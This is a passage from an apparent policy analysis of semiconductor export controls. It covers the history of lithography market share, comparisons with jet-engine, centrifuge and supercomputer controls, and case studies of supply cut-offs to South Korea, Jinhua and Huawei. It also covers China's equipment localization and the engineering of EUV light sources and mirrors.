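During the same years, American companies lost their lead in lithography to companies in allied countries, which could buy American machines freely. Perkin-Elmer had introduced a projection aligner in 1973 that made the previous generation of equipment obsolete. In 1978 another American firm, GCA, announced the first commercial stepper, which prints one small area of the wafer at a time. This is slower but allows finer patterns. *Determinants of Microlithography Industry Leadership* (Chuma and Aoshima, 2003) puts GCA's share of the stepper market at about 90 percent around 1980.

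The Japanese government started a joint research programme with five chipmakers in 1976 because it feared that IBM would dominate computing. The programme cost about $72 million a year, less than Texas Instruments alone spent on research in 1977. The camera makers Nikon and Canon were not members, but they got contracts to build prototypes (Pieczulewski, 1995, *Benchmarking Semiconductor Lithography Equipment Development & Sourcing Practices Among Leading-Edge U.S. Manufacturers*). The payment covered only a fifth to a quarter of Canon's development costs. Precise specifications from five large potential customers helped more, because the engineers then knew what to build and had some reason to expect that somebody would buy it.

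Nikon took a GCA machine apart to learn how it worked. Nikon's first prototype was "a very lousy machine", according to an industry account that Pieczulewski quotes. Japanese chipmakers still put it in a factory next to a GCA stepper, compared the two for three or four years and helped Nikon improve its own. Nikon sold its first commercial model in 1980 and led the Japanese market by 1983. In 1985 it roughly split the world stepper market with GCA.

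GCA contributed to its own decline. By 1980 Japanese customers were complaining that its steppers were unreliable and slow, and a former executive recalled that the company knew but did not respond. GCA also bought its lenses from outside, whereas Nikon made its own. Sematech, the American chipmakers' research consortium, later spent $60 million to $80 million, by one analyst's estimate, trying to rescue GCA. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Computer Chip Venture Faces Setback*, many people in the industry came to think GCA's newest machine was better than anything from Nikon or Canon, but few chipmakers bought it.

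ASML, which former Philips staff founded in 1984, then overtook the Japanese firms. These are the companies' shares of the lithography market, in percent:

| Year | Perkin-Elmer (later SVGL) | GCA | Nikon | Canon | ASML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 32.6 | 10.4 | 13.5 | 15.8 | Not yet founded |
| 1989 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 37.9 | 24.1 | 8.8 |
| 1995 | – | – | 45 | 29 | 14 |
| 2000 | – | – | 36 | 21 | 30 |
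| 2002, first half | – | – | 31 | 20 | 45 |

The first two rows come from Pieczulewski and the rest from Chuma and Aoshima, who may define the market a little differently. A dash means they give no figure. By 2011 ASML was shipping 57 percent of all units, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Can Nikon or Canon Ever Catch ASML in the Lithography Market?* It later developed EUV, which left it without a competitor at the leading edge.

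Many people in the industry credited ASML's rise to outsourcing and to a modular design that made outsourcing easy. Chuma and Aoshima interviewed ASML, Nikon and Canon and doubted this. They thought lithography had changed from an engineering business into a scientific one, which put Nikon and Canon at a disadvantage because they did most of their research in-house. For example, Nikon's early steppers depended on the skill of the craftsmen who did the final polishing of the lenses, and the Japanese firms had better lenses until the mid-1990s. Then lens makers began to measure light waves precisely enough to trace each flaw to its cause. ASML's supplier, Carl Zeiss, could do this as well as Nikon, and the difference in lens quality practically disappeared. A lead based on craftsmen's skill can last for years, then mostly disappear once others can measure what the craftsmen were doing.

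Unlike Chinese toolmakers today, both newcomers could buy the leader's current machine, sell to the best chipmakers in the world and share suppliers with their competitors. But the controls may have given Chinese toolmakers customers as patient as Nikon's were.

These changes later limited the American government's control over lithography machines. The United States had most of the world's lithography industry in 1982, but 40 years later it needed Dutch and Japanese consent to withhold the machines. A country can lose control of a chokepoint to its allies even if its adversaries make no progress.

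### Jet engines and the growing difficulty of copying

Nikon took a rival's machine apart and matched it within a few years, but China may find this harder to do. Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that this kind of copying has become much more difficult. They compare China with Germany, a rising power before the First World War, which built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, whose design had outclassed every earlier warship. China has had great trouble matching American stealth fighters, even with modern communications and cyber-espionage.

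They argue that weapons have become exponentially more complex, so stolen drawings and samples give an imitator less of what it needs. The imitator still has to build up the industrial base and the experience to make thousands of parts work together. They say this takes about as much time and money as developing the weapon itself, so imitation no longer saves either.

Some simple arithmetic shows why complexity matters so much. Suppose a machine has n parts, any one of which can stop it, and each part works with probability r, independently of the others. The whole machine works with probability

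r^n

A machine with 100 parts works about 90 percent of the time if it needs every part and each part works 99.9 percent of the time. With 1,000 such parts, it works only 37 percent of the time. An EUV machine has roughly 100,000 parts, and at that scale each part would have to work 99.9999 percent of the time for the machine to work 90 percent of the time. Real machines have backups, and many of their faults are minor, but each part still has to be more reliable as the number of parts grows.

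The Gillis use fighter engines as one example in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019). They write that even a 0.1 percent chance of failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. They describe China as behind in turbofans, the engines modern fighters use, and point to engine trouble in the J-15, a Chinese naval fighter. Western governments stopped selling arms to China in 1989, and 30 years later China had not closed the gap.

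That figure needs care partly because Russia sold China fighter engines during this period, which gave China better engines than it could make but also reduced the pressure to make its own. China has since fitted domestic engines to newer fighters, so the gap has probably narrowed. An air force also wants engines that match the enemy's, while a country that wants AI chips can accept inefficient machines if it will pay for more of them. The Gillis' argument is therefore stronger evidence about how long China will take to equal ASML than about how long it will take to print usable chips.

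### Uranium centrifuges and tacit knowledge

Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A gas centrifuge spins a gaseous uranium compound very fast, so that the slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 drift outwards. Engineers then draw off gas from nearer the centre, which contains a little more uranium-235, and pass it through many more machines in turn. The process can make fuel for power stations or, if continued long enough, material for a bomb. Governments have tried to stop the technology from spreading mainly by controlling exports.

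Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) examined centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that governments could control. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with very modest technical and human resources, and that access to the technology stopped being a constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. MIT News' *3 Questions* reports that today's controls would not have stopped those earlier programmes.

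Kemp's explanation is that the technology stayed the same while countries' abilities grew. A bomb needs the same enriched uranium today as it did in 1970, so a programme only has to meet the old standard, however much centrifuges have improved. That threshold is fixed, and controls on the basic centrifuge held for perhaps 10 to 20 years. Very few of the countries that could build centrifuges went on to build bombs. Kemp concludes that governments should use politics and international norms to reduce demand for nuclear weapons, because they can do little to control the supply of technology.

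MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, seem to have reached the opposite conclusion about a different part of the same project. They studied the design of the bomb itself, using the historical record and designers' recollections, and found that tacit knowledge was crucial. They wrote in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many to work on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if all designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented", and any country that wanted them again would have to come closer to reinventing them than to copying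 them.

The two findings fit together fairly well. Tacit knowledge makes each newcomer repeat much of the work, but it doesn't stop them from finishing, especially if they are building an old design with better general industry than the pioneers had. The amount of repeated work depends on the machine. Kemp's conclusion covers only the basic centrifuge, and a lithography machine has many more parts and needs very precise optics. His conclusion applies better to older chipmaking processes that are good enough for some purpose than to EUV.

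### Supercomputer limits that Washington kept raising

In the 1990s the United States required a licence to export computers above a certain speed to countries such as China and Russia. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and kept raising the limit. Johnson (2000), testifying for the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, said that a January 1996 policy had raised the speed up to which most computers needed no licence from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS. The limit for Russia and China was 28,000 by August 2000 and rose from 85,000 to 190,000 in January 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports seven revisions since 1993 and a nearly thousandfold rise in eight years. The limit therefore doubled about every ten months, and each level lasted little more than a year on average.

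Ordinary chips were improving quickly, so a fixed limit would soon have covered office equipment. But officials also raised the limit ahead of the market. The administration justified the 190,000 limit by saying that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002. The GAO contacted the ten companies the administration had named and found that only Unisys was making such a server. Defence officials told the GAO that they had based the level on the market and on what they thought they could control, not on what a foreign military could do with the computers.

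Clustering, or linking many ordinary computers to work as one, was a better argument for dropping the controls. The GAO itself had reported in December 2000 that clustering had made the controls ineffective, and the State Department repeated the point in 2002. The Defense Department disagreed in an October 2001 analysis, which found that a cluster did not provide the same capabilities as a single powerful machine. The GAO added that clusters were harder to run than to build. This dispute matters less for AI, because developers already train large models on clusters of thousands of chips.

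Enforcement was also weak. In 1997 exporters sent several high-performance computers without a licence to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and one Chinese military user, according to a GAO summary, *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. By 2002, American officials in China had more than 700 overdue checks on how buyers were using exported machines.

The most serious failure was that the limits did not prevent what they were meant to prevent. In 2001 the US government's nuclear weapons agency concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to Chinese weapons designers, but the limit for exports to China had been nearly three times that since August 2000. A government can keep controls in place for years by adjusting them to whatever the market sells, without affecting the capability it was worried about.

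### The durations side by side

| Case | Period | Why the period ends there | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom embargo on Soviet computing | 1949–1994 | Western governments ended the embargo, with the Soviet lag never closed | 45 years |
| GCA's lead in steppers | 1978–1985 | Nikon drew level | About 7 years |
| Japanese lead in steppers | 1985–2002 | ASML overtook Nikon | About 17 years |
| Western embargo and lead in fighter engines over China | 1989–2019 | The Gillis' evidence ends, with China still behind | At least 30 years |
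| Control of basic centrifuges | 1960s to 1970s or 1980s | Modest states could build their own | Roughly 10 to 20 years |
| A typical US supercomputer limit | 1993–2002 | Washington raised it | A little over 1 year |

Several of these numbers depend on which dates are chosen. GCA's lead would be 12 years if it were counted until about 1990, when Nikon had clearly become first in the world. The Soviet Union was still behind in computing, and China in engines, at the end of the periods given here, so those leads lasted at least that long. The end of CoCom is also weak evidence about Soviet engineering, because the Soviet Union collapsed before its engineers caught up.

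Six cases give very little information about probabilities. Two of them lasted 30 years or more. Even if the six were a random sample of all technology controls and leads, the standard 95 percent confidence interval for the share that last that long would run from 4 to 78 percent. The sample is not random, because people write about controls that failed embarrassingly or held for a surprisingly long time, and a control that lasted for an ordinary period may leave no literature.

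The Soviet Union was under embargo but also had central planning and tiny production volumes, so its experience can't show what an embargo alone would do to a country with large commercial chipmakers. Nikon and ASML faced no embargo, so their cases are mainly useful as evidence of how quickly competent firms with willing customers can overtake a leader.

These few cases show that some controls last more than a few years, that a superpower with spies and money can fail to catch up, and that a near-monopoly can be lost quickly, as GCA's was within a decade. The leads that lasted longest were over rivals trying to match a complex product that kept improving, while the centrifuge controls failed against countries that needed only an old design. A Chinese attempt to equal ASML's newest machine would be more like the fighter engine case, and an attempt to make enough older chips to pass a fixed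 amount of computing power would be more like the centrifuge case.

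## What happened when supplies were cut off

Sudden cut-offs give clearer evidence than embargoes that run for decades, because less else changes in the meantime. Analysts can compare a buyer's position before and after the cut-off, and sometimes compare that buyer with others that kept their supply. Economists call this a natural experiment, and the chip industry has had at least five since 2018. Buyers replaced the simplest inputs within a year or so, but the most specialised ones only partly or not at all.

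### Neon and hydrogen fluoride

The lasers in DUV lithography machines need neon. Before 2022 two Ukrainian companies, Ingas and Cryoin, purified roughly half of the neon that chipmakers used. Both stopped when Russia invaded in February 2022, and prices rose severalfold, but no major chipmaker seems to have halted production for lack of neon. Fabs had stocks. Neon also comes from air, so any steelworks with a large air-separation plant can collect it, and new suppliers mostly needed purification equipment. By October 2022 SK hynix was getting about 40 percent of its neon from South Korean producers.

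Economists have studied Japan's restrictions on South Korea more closely. In July 2019 Japan replaced bulk export licences with a separate licence for each contract on three chemicals sent to South Korea: hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers; photoresist; and fluorinated polyimide, a film used in flexible displays. Japan said South Korea had failed to prevent the resale of strategic goods, but Shinzo Abe, then prime minister, later wrote that a dispute over wartime forced labour had led to the decision. Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023, after 44 months, according to the South Korean foreign ministry's *Japan to lift restrictions on export of 3 chip components to Korea* (2023).

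*The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2023) compares Japan's exports of the restricted chemicals to South Korea with its sales of the same chemicals to other countries and its sales of other products, from January 2017 to May 2021. It estimates that the restrictions cut hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea by 87.9 percent in value and 97.5 percent in weight, which implies that the price per kilogram rose nearly fivefold. Korean fabs may have stopped buying the ordinary grades and kept buying the purest, which are the hardest to make.

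The hydrogen fluoride estimate is fairly robust. It stays clearly negative even if South Korea's trend diverged from the comparison group's nine times as much after the restrictions as it ever did before them. But Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to the United States rose by 94.6 percent over the same period, and some of the increase may have gone on to South Korea. If so, the estimate overstates how much Japanese hydrogen fluoride South Korea lost.

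South Korea already had another large supplier in China, which provided 63 percent of its hydrogen fluoride imports in 2018, compared with Japan's 32 percent, by Makioka and Zhang's count. Korean firms also increased domestic production. According to Asia Economy's *A Wake-Up Call for Accelerated Localization*, fears that Samsung and SK hynix would have to stop production proved unfounded.

The Japanese suppliers did worse. Morita Chemical sent more than 90 percent of its exports to South Korea and got no permits for six months. Its annual profit fell by 90 percent, as Asia Economy's *Japan Resumed Semiconductor Material Exports, but Korea's Market Share Recovery Remains Difficult* reports. A year after Japan lifted the restrictions, Japanese suppliers had won back only about a third of the market share they had lost.

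### Photoresist and polyimide

Makioka and Zhang found no fall in Japan's exports of photoresist or polyimide to South Korea. This is weak evidence that South Korea could have coped without them, because it never really lost access to either. The photoresist restriction covered only the kind used in EUV lithography. Japan relaxed it within six months, and from December 2019 exporters could again get licences for three years' supply (Shilov, 2019, *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea*).

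Even so, South Korean chipmakers started looking for other suppliers. These are Japan's shares of South Korea's imports:

| Chemical | 2018 | 2022 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | Over 40% | About 10% | Over 20% (2023) |
| Photoresist | 93.2% | 77.4% | 65.4% (2024) |
| Fluorinated polyimide | About 90% | About 90% | – |

The first and last rows come from Asia Economy. The photoresist shares come from Asia Economy's *Dependence on SoBuJang Decreased* and, for 2024, from SemiMedia (2025). Other counts differ, sometimes by a lot. Asia Economy's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*, which uses Korean trade association data, gives Japan's share of polyimide as 42.9 percent in 2019 and 33.3 percent in 2022. In Makioka and Zhang's data, it was 21 percent in 2018. Customs categories are wider than the products that fabs need, so the direction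 of change in each row is more reliable than the level.

South Korea's dependence on Japanese photoresist fell by about 28 percentage points in six years. It had advantages that China lacks, including two of the world's best memory makers as customers, government money, and Japanese photoresist to test its own against. That figure also overstates the change, because JSR, a Japanese photoresist maker, got around the restrictions by supplying South Korea from a joint venture in Belgium, so some imports recorded as Belgian are from a Japanese company. By 2020, South Korea was already spending more on Japanese photoresist than in 2018, because demand was growing faster than Japan's share was falling.

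The main delay comes after the laboratory work. TrendForce (2025) reports that substitutes developed by Korean firms take years to qualify for mass production. A fab tunes its exposure and etching steps to a particular photoresist, so a new one can disrupt a working process. South Korea still depended entirely on Japan for the insulating film in chip substrates four years after the restrictions began.

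### Jinhua, Huawei and design software

Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese start-up, had spent more than $5 billion on a DRAM plant and was close to starting production when the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List on 30 October 2018. American firms need a licence to supply foreign organisations on the list, and the department usually refuses to grant one. Two days after the listing, the Justice Department announced charges that Jinhua had stolen trade secrets from Micron. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers within days, and Jinhua never reached the production it had planned. A US judge acquitted the company in 2024.

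This was probably the most effective of the five cut-offs, because a new plant needs its suppliers' engineers on site and Jinhua had no stock or experience to rely on. But China's DRAM industry survived. CXMT could still buy American tools after 2018 and started production in 2019. American Affairs' *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry* says that an American industry association alleged in 2023 that Huawei was working with Jinhua to expand its own chipmaking.

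Huawei had more than a year of warning before it lost its supply from TSMC. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but TSMC could still make its chips in Taiwan. A year later Washington extended the rule to chips that foreign fabs made for Huawei with American equipment, and TSMC made its last shipments to Huawei in September 2020. According to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by Gregory Allen, Huawei had stockpiled enough American chips to meet several years of demand before the United States closed the loopholes.

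Huawei's revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, partly because it had sold its Honor phone brand, and recovered to 862 billion by 2024. SMIC replaced TSMC as Huawei's chipmaker, partly by adapting designs that Huawei had used at TSMC, and in 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7 nm SMIC processor. The replacement took about three years and was less advanced, since TSMC had been making Huawei's phone processors at 5 nm before the cut-off. SMIC made the 7 nm chips on imported machines, so Huawei still depended on foreign chipmaking tools.

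TSMC lost a customer that had provided about 14 percent of its revenue in 2019, but its revenue still grew by nearly a fifth in 2021 because other companies were waiting for the capacity. Unlike Morita's customers, most of TSMC's had no alternatives.

The fifth cut-off lasted five weeks. In late May 2025 the United States told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, the leading sellers of chip-design software, to stop supplying China without a licence. It withdrew the order in early July as part of a trade truce. That was far too short a time to find out whether Chinese firms could replace the software, and designers could keep using much of what they had already installed.

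The halt may have mattered more as a warning to other Chinese firms. Allen reports that Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese maker of flash memory, began a campaign in 2019 to remove American suppliers. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on it full time, even though no significant American controls applied to the company at the time. YMTC had seen what happened to other Chinese firms, so even a short halt might have a lasting effect on firms it barely touched.

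### What suppliers and buyers did next

These five cases are all unusual in some way, so evidence from more firms is useful. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) matched American lists of restricted Chinese organisations with a database of suppliers and their customers. They compared American firms that had a newly listed Chinese customer with similar exporters to China that did not, from three years before the listing to three years after.

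The affected suppliers stopped selling to listed customers, as Washington intended. They also ended relationships with other Chinese customers 50 to 75 percent more often than the comparison firms, and started 60 to 68 percent fewer new relationships with them. They may have feared that those customers would resell to listed firms or be listed later. The researchers found no increase in the suppliers' customers in the United States or allied countries over the next three years. The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent, but they did not significantly cut capital investment.

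Investors expected losses. An affected supplier's share price fell 2.5 percent more than expected from overall market movements in the 20 days after a listing. Across 156 suppliers, the lost market value was about $130 billion.

The listed Chinese firms recovered better. They started more relationships with Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Suppliers outside the United States and China, especially those in allied countries, earned more revenue after their Chinese customers were listed. Crosignani and colleagues give the example of ASML, which sold more machines to Chinese firms until the Dutch government restricted those sales several years later. The US controls seem to have moved business to allied countries as well as to Chinese firms.

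The study is good evidence that listed firms looked for substitutes, but it only counts relationships, so a new Chinese supplier counts the same whether its product is as good as the American one or barely works. It covers telecoms and transport as well as chips. Its data end in the third quarter of 2023, so it provides little evidence about the October 2022 controls on chipmaking equipment. Its main analysis also leaves out 17 suppliers whose largest share-price fall was not caused by a customer's first listing. Leaving them out may exaggerate the damage, though the researchers report similar but noisier results with those firms included.

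The toolmakers' accounts look quite different. Allen collected the Chinese revenue of the six largest chip equipment companies from 2016 to 2024, using an estimate for 2024. The three American companies are all large sellers to Chinese fabs, and their combined revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year. Revenue at ASML and the two Japanese companies also grew faster in China.

Allen thinks Chinese fabs were buying early because they expected tighter controls. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and the Dutch deposition company ASM both told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to absorb what they had bought, so some machines were probably still in storage. The sales figures don't show that controls were harmless to the toolmakers. Some of this revenue would otherwise have come in later years, and the figures can't show what the companies would have sold without controls.

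The American companies also changed where they shipped from. Their sales of equipment to China were 1.1 times the value of American exports of such equipment to China in 2016, 1.5 times in 2020 and 3.1 times in 2024. Early American rules mostly covered goods shipped from American soil, and the companies could supply Chinese customers from factories in places such as Singapore. Some of the apparent cut-off in American trade statistics was due to this change in shipping.

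### How much Chinese toolmakers sell at home

The localization rate is Chinese suppliers' share of the equipment that fabs in China buy. The broker Bernstein estimates that it rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to Hindustan Times. *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase*, by the market research firm Yole Group, gives 8 percent for 2021 and 23.2 percent for 2025.

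The China Semiconductor Industry Association gives a higher figure of 35 percent for 2025, up from 25 percent in 2024. The consultancy Deloitte China also gives 35 percent for 2025 and values the market at $55.9 billion, while Yole values it at $46.7 billion. These estimates imply that Chinese toolmakers sold either about $20 billion or about $11 billion of equipment at home that year.

The lower figure is probably closer, because Bernstein and Yole roughly agree and have less reason than a Chinese industry association to report success. TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) reports that the association's figure passed a national target of 30 percent. But the 2015 industrial plan that Allen quotes set a 30 percent target for 20–14 nm equipment. If this is the same target, an average that includes older, easier-to-make equipment doesn't show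 that China met it.

Foreign toolmakers have lost share in China, but their sales there have grown. By Yole's figures, the Chinese market grew from $30.0 billion in 2021 to $46.7 billion in 2025. Over those four years of rapid localization, Chinese toolmakers' sales in the market rose from about $2.4 billion to $10.8 billion, while foreign toolmakers' sales rose 30 percent, from about $27.6 billion to $35.9 billion.

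The averages also hide large differences between tools. These are 2025 localization rates from Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026* (2026):

| Equipment | Chinese suppliers' share in China |
|---|---|
| Deposition | Over 30% |
| Etching and cleaning | Over 30% |
| Polishing and thinning | Over 30% |
| Ion implantation (firing atoms into the silicon to change its conductivity) | About 12% |
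| Photoresist coating and developing | About 12% |
| Inspection and measurement | About 12% |
| Lithography | Under 5% |

The industry association's figure for etching and deposition is over 40 percent. Yole adds that the lithography machines Chinese companies sell are mostly for packaging, and these print much coarser patterns than a fab needs for its transistors. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts China's output of its new DUV machines at five a year, compared with 130 for ASML.

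If Chinese fabs, like chipmakers worldwide, spend about a fifth of their equipment budget with ASML, Chinese toolmakers could in principle supply the other 80 percent and the fabs would still depend on ASML for scanners. The localization rate is therefore a poor measure of how close China is to making chips without foreign toolmakers, because a fab needs every step to work, though it is a reasonable measure of how much money those toolmakers stand to lose.

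The materials are harder to measure. Japanese firms have more than 70 percent of the world market for photoresist, which is a different product from the coating machines in the table. In May 2026 the state-owned China Daily, citing sources at Chinese chipmakers, reported "significant progress" in the potential to produce photoresist domestically (Ma, 2026, *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency*). The report is about potential rather than actual output, and the newspaper has an interest in good news.

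Asia Economy's *The Worst-Case Scenario China Feared* reported in December 2025 that Japan had stopped shipping photoresist to China. A complete halt seems unlikely, since photoresist runs out quickly and SMIC and CXMT were still selling chips in volume in mid-2026. If Japan did stop some shipments, it may have restricted only certain kinds of photoresist, as it did with South Korea.

### Did the controls speed up replacement?

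In CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell argue that the main effect of the controls has been to speed up China's move to domestic equipment. The Chinese government had spent heavily on the industry since 2014, they write, but Chinese chipmakers preferred foreign tools, and domestic suppliers still had only 10 to 15 percent of the market when the controls tightened. The controls then gave chipmakers a reason to buy the domestic tools the government had been subsidising.

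American Affairs argued similarly in early 2024 that the 2015 targets were "wildly unrealistic" and that Chinese chip companies largely ignored them until the controls made foreign supply unreliable.

Allen, at the same think tank, disagrees that the controls caused China's drive for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. China set that goal in a 2006 science plan. The 2015 plan called for Chinese suppliers to provide half of the equipment for 90–32 nm before 2020, and for domestic immersion DUV machines before 2025 and domestic EUV machines before 2030. Allen found that research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, and somewhat more slowly after 2021.

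He also points to solar panels and electric cars. The United States did not restrict exports of the equipment for making solar cells, and China now dominates both the cells and the equipment.

Each side's evidence has problems. Shivakumar and colleagues mention that China's chip output fell by 9.8 percent in 2022 following the controls, but the main controls came in October, so they can explain little of that year's fall. The jump in localization they report, from 25 to 35 percent between 2024 and 2025, may also be partly an effect of stockpiling. Chinese fabs bought unusual amounts of foreign equipment in 2023 and 2024, which held down the domestic share. That share would have risen afterwards even if Chinese toolmakers had sold no more than before.

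Allen's spending data leave out Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's main lithography company, and Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, because neither publishes its spending. These may be the firms whose work the controls changed most. Growth would also be expected to slow at companies that started from almost nothing. Allen presents his reading as only plausible.

He cites a Bernstein analysis which found that a product's complexity predicts China's progress better than the severity of the controls on it. A deeper problem with this comparison across industries is that governments chose to control the most complex products. Slow progress in lithography could therefore mean that controls delay replacement, that they speed it up from a very slow start, or that they make no difference. Solar panels show that China can replace foreign equipment without controls, but not whether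 controls make it do so faster.

The New York Fed study is less exposed to this problem because it compares listed Chinese firms with unlisted ones. It found that listing increased the number of new Chinese suppliers. This finding and YMTC's campaign make it fairly clear that controls, or the fear of them, changed what Chinese companies wanted to buy. Allen accepts that controls raised the desire for domestic tools but denies that this is enough to produce better ones.

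An earlier CSET policy paper lists five things that would help China build advanced chipmaking tools: foreign components, subsidies, technical documents and machines to copy, engineers with experience abroad, and fabs willing to test new tools and report problems. Chinese toolmakers had trouble finding such fabs at the time, but controls have since given them some. SMIC, YMTC and CXMT now use Hwatsing's polishing machines in production, which helps Hwatsing improve them, according to CSET.

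Since 2022, however, the controls have also restricted two other items on the list, American components and the services of American engineers. The overall effect on a tool depends on which of the five was holding it back. A polishing machine that was nearly good enough mostly needed a customer, but a willing customer helps much less with a scanner, because scanners need lenses, light sources and stages that few firms in the world can make.

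This would explain why localization is further along in polishing, etching and deposition. It also suggests that the controls probably led China to replace older, simpler tools some years sooner, but could have either sped up or delayed replacement of the most advanced ones. New purchasing rules will also push chipmakers toward domestic tools. Beijing reportedly now requires them to buy at least half of their new equipment from domestic suppliers before it approves a fab expansion, according to *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (van Gerven, 2026).

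A purchasing rule can't provide the experience of running a tool at the leading edge. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026) finds that some Chinese toolmakers have early tools capable of 7 nm, but identifies a lack of close feedback from fabs as the main barrier to good yields at advanced nodes. A fab that already struggles to get enough working chips from imported machines has little spare capacity to test unproven ones.

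## What it takes to copy an EUV lithography machine

A Chinese fab that can't buy an American polishing tool can now buy a Chinese one, but it has no such alternative for EUV. Chinese engineers therefore have to build their own version of a machine that weighs about 180 tons and costs around $250 million, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). They can apparently make EUV light already, but there is much weaker evidence that they can make enough of it, focus it well and keep it on for weeks.

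### Making light from tin

ASML makes 13.5 nm light by blowing up droplets of tin, because lamps can't produce it and neither can any laser powerful enough for a fab. A droplet generator, which ASML buys from the United States, melts the tin, pushes it through a nozzle and vibrates the stream so that it breaks into even drops. Fomenkov's *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM* (2019), a slide set by an ASML engineer, describes the machines that started volume production. Their droplets were 27 micrometres wide, about a third of the width of a hair, and flew at 80 metres a second, with 50,000 passing every second.

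A weak laser pulse flattens each tin droplet into a disc about 0.4 mm wide. A much stronger pulse then turns the disc into plasma, a gas so hot that the tin atoms have lost many of their electrons. The plasma gives off EUV light. The laser has to hit its target 100,000 times a second, and the droplets are only 1.6 mm apart, so each explosion can deform the next droplet.

The German company TRUMPF makes the laser, which strengthens a weak pulse of infrared light in a chain of carbon dioxide amplifiers. The plasma reflects some of that light back towards the amplifiers, which would strengthen it too, so engineers had to find ways to block it.

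Most of the laser's energy never becomes useful light. Fomenkov gives 21.5 kilowatts of laser power on the droplets, and 6 percent of it turns into EUV, which makes about 1,290 W at the plasma. The collector, a curved mirror that gathers the light, reflects 41 percent of what reaches it, and the source keeps a tenth in reserve to even out weak pulses:

1,290 × 0.41 × 0.9 = about 480 W

The machine delivered only 250 W at intermediate focus, the point where light leaves the source and enters the rest of the machine. About half of the remaining light was therefore lost elsewhere, probably because the collector catches only part of it and gas in the chamber absorbs some. A developer who measured at the plasma would report about five times the 250 W.

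### Keeping the collector clean

Droplets of that size and number add up to about 300 grams of tin a day, and the collector mirror sits right next to the explosions. ASML fills the chamber with hydrogen at about a thousandth of atmospheric pressure. The hydrogen slows the tin particles, carries away heat and combines with tin on the mirror to form a gas that pumps can remove.

In an early production model, the NXE:3300B, the collector lost 0.6 percent of its reflectivity for every billion pulses, and replacing it took 120 hours. In the later NXE:3400B, the loss was 0.15 percent and replacement took 28 hours. If a fab replaced the collector after a 15 percent loss and the laser fired at 50,000 droplets a second, the early machine would run for about six days and then stop for five. The later one would run for 23 days and stop for a little over one.

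The early machine also produced only 80 W, a third of the later one's power. So a source working well for an afternoon in a laboratory is weak evidence that a fab could use it.

### Mirrors that almost nobody can make

Each EUV mirror has more than 100 very thin layers, mostly alternating molybdenum and silicon. A pair of layers is about 7 nm thick, roughly half a wavelength, so that the faint reflections from all the pairs add up. Even so, a good mirror reflects only about 70 percent of the light, and the light has to bounce off about ten of them, including the mask, on its way to the wafer:

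0.70^10 = 2.8 percent
0.65^10 = 1.3 percent

Mirrors that reflected 65 percent of the light would deliver less than half as much to the wafer, so the fab would need a source more than twice as powerful to make the same number of chips.

A mirror with the wrong shape blurs the pattern, and more light can't correct that. According to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*, if an EUV mirror were as large as the Earth, its biggest bump would be the size of a toy car. For some of these mirrors, even ASML has only one supplier, Zeiss, which takes months to make them. Zeiss also has to measure each surface as precisely as it polishes it.

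ASML had expected optics to be its biggest problem, but Zeiss solved it fairly early, as Hofman relates in *Making EUV* (2022), a company history. The light source took most of the following decade. China can't buy mirrors from Zeiss, so the mirrors may take it longer than the light source.

### Moving the wafer in a vacuum

Air absorbs EUV light, so the light has to travel through a vacuum. Many ordinary materials slowly release gas in a vacuum, which can contaminate the mirrors, so ASML's engineers had to reconsider which materials they could use and how to clean them.

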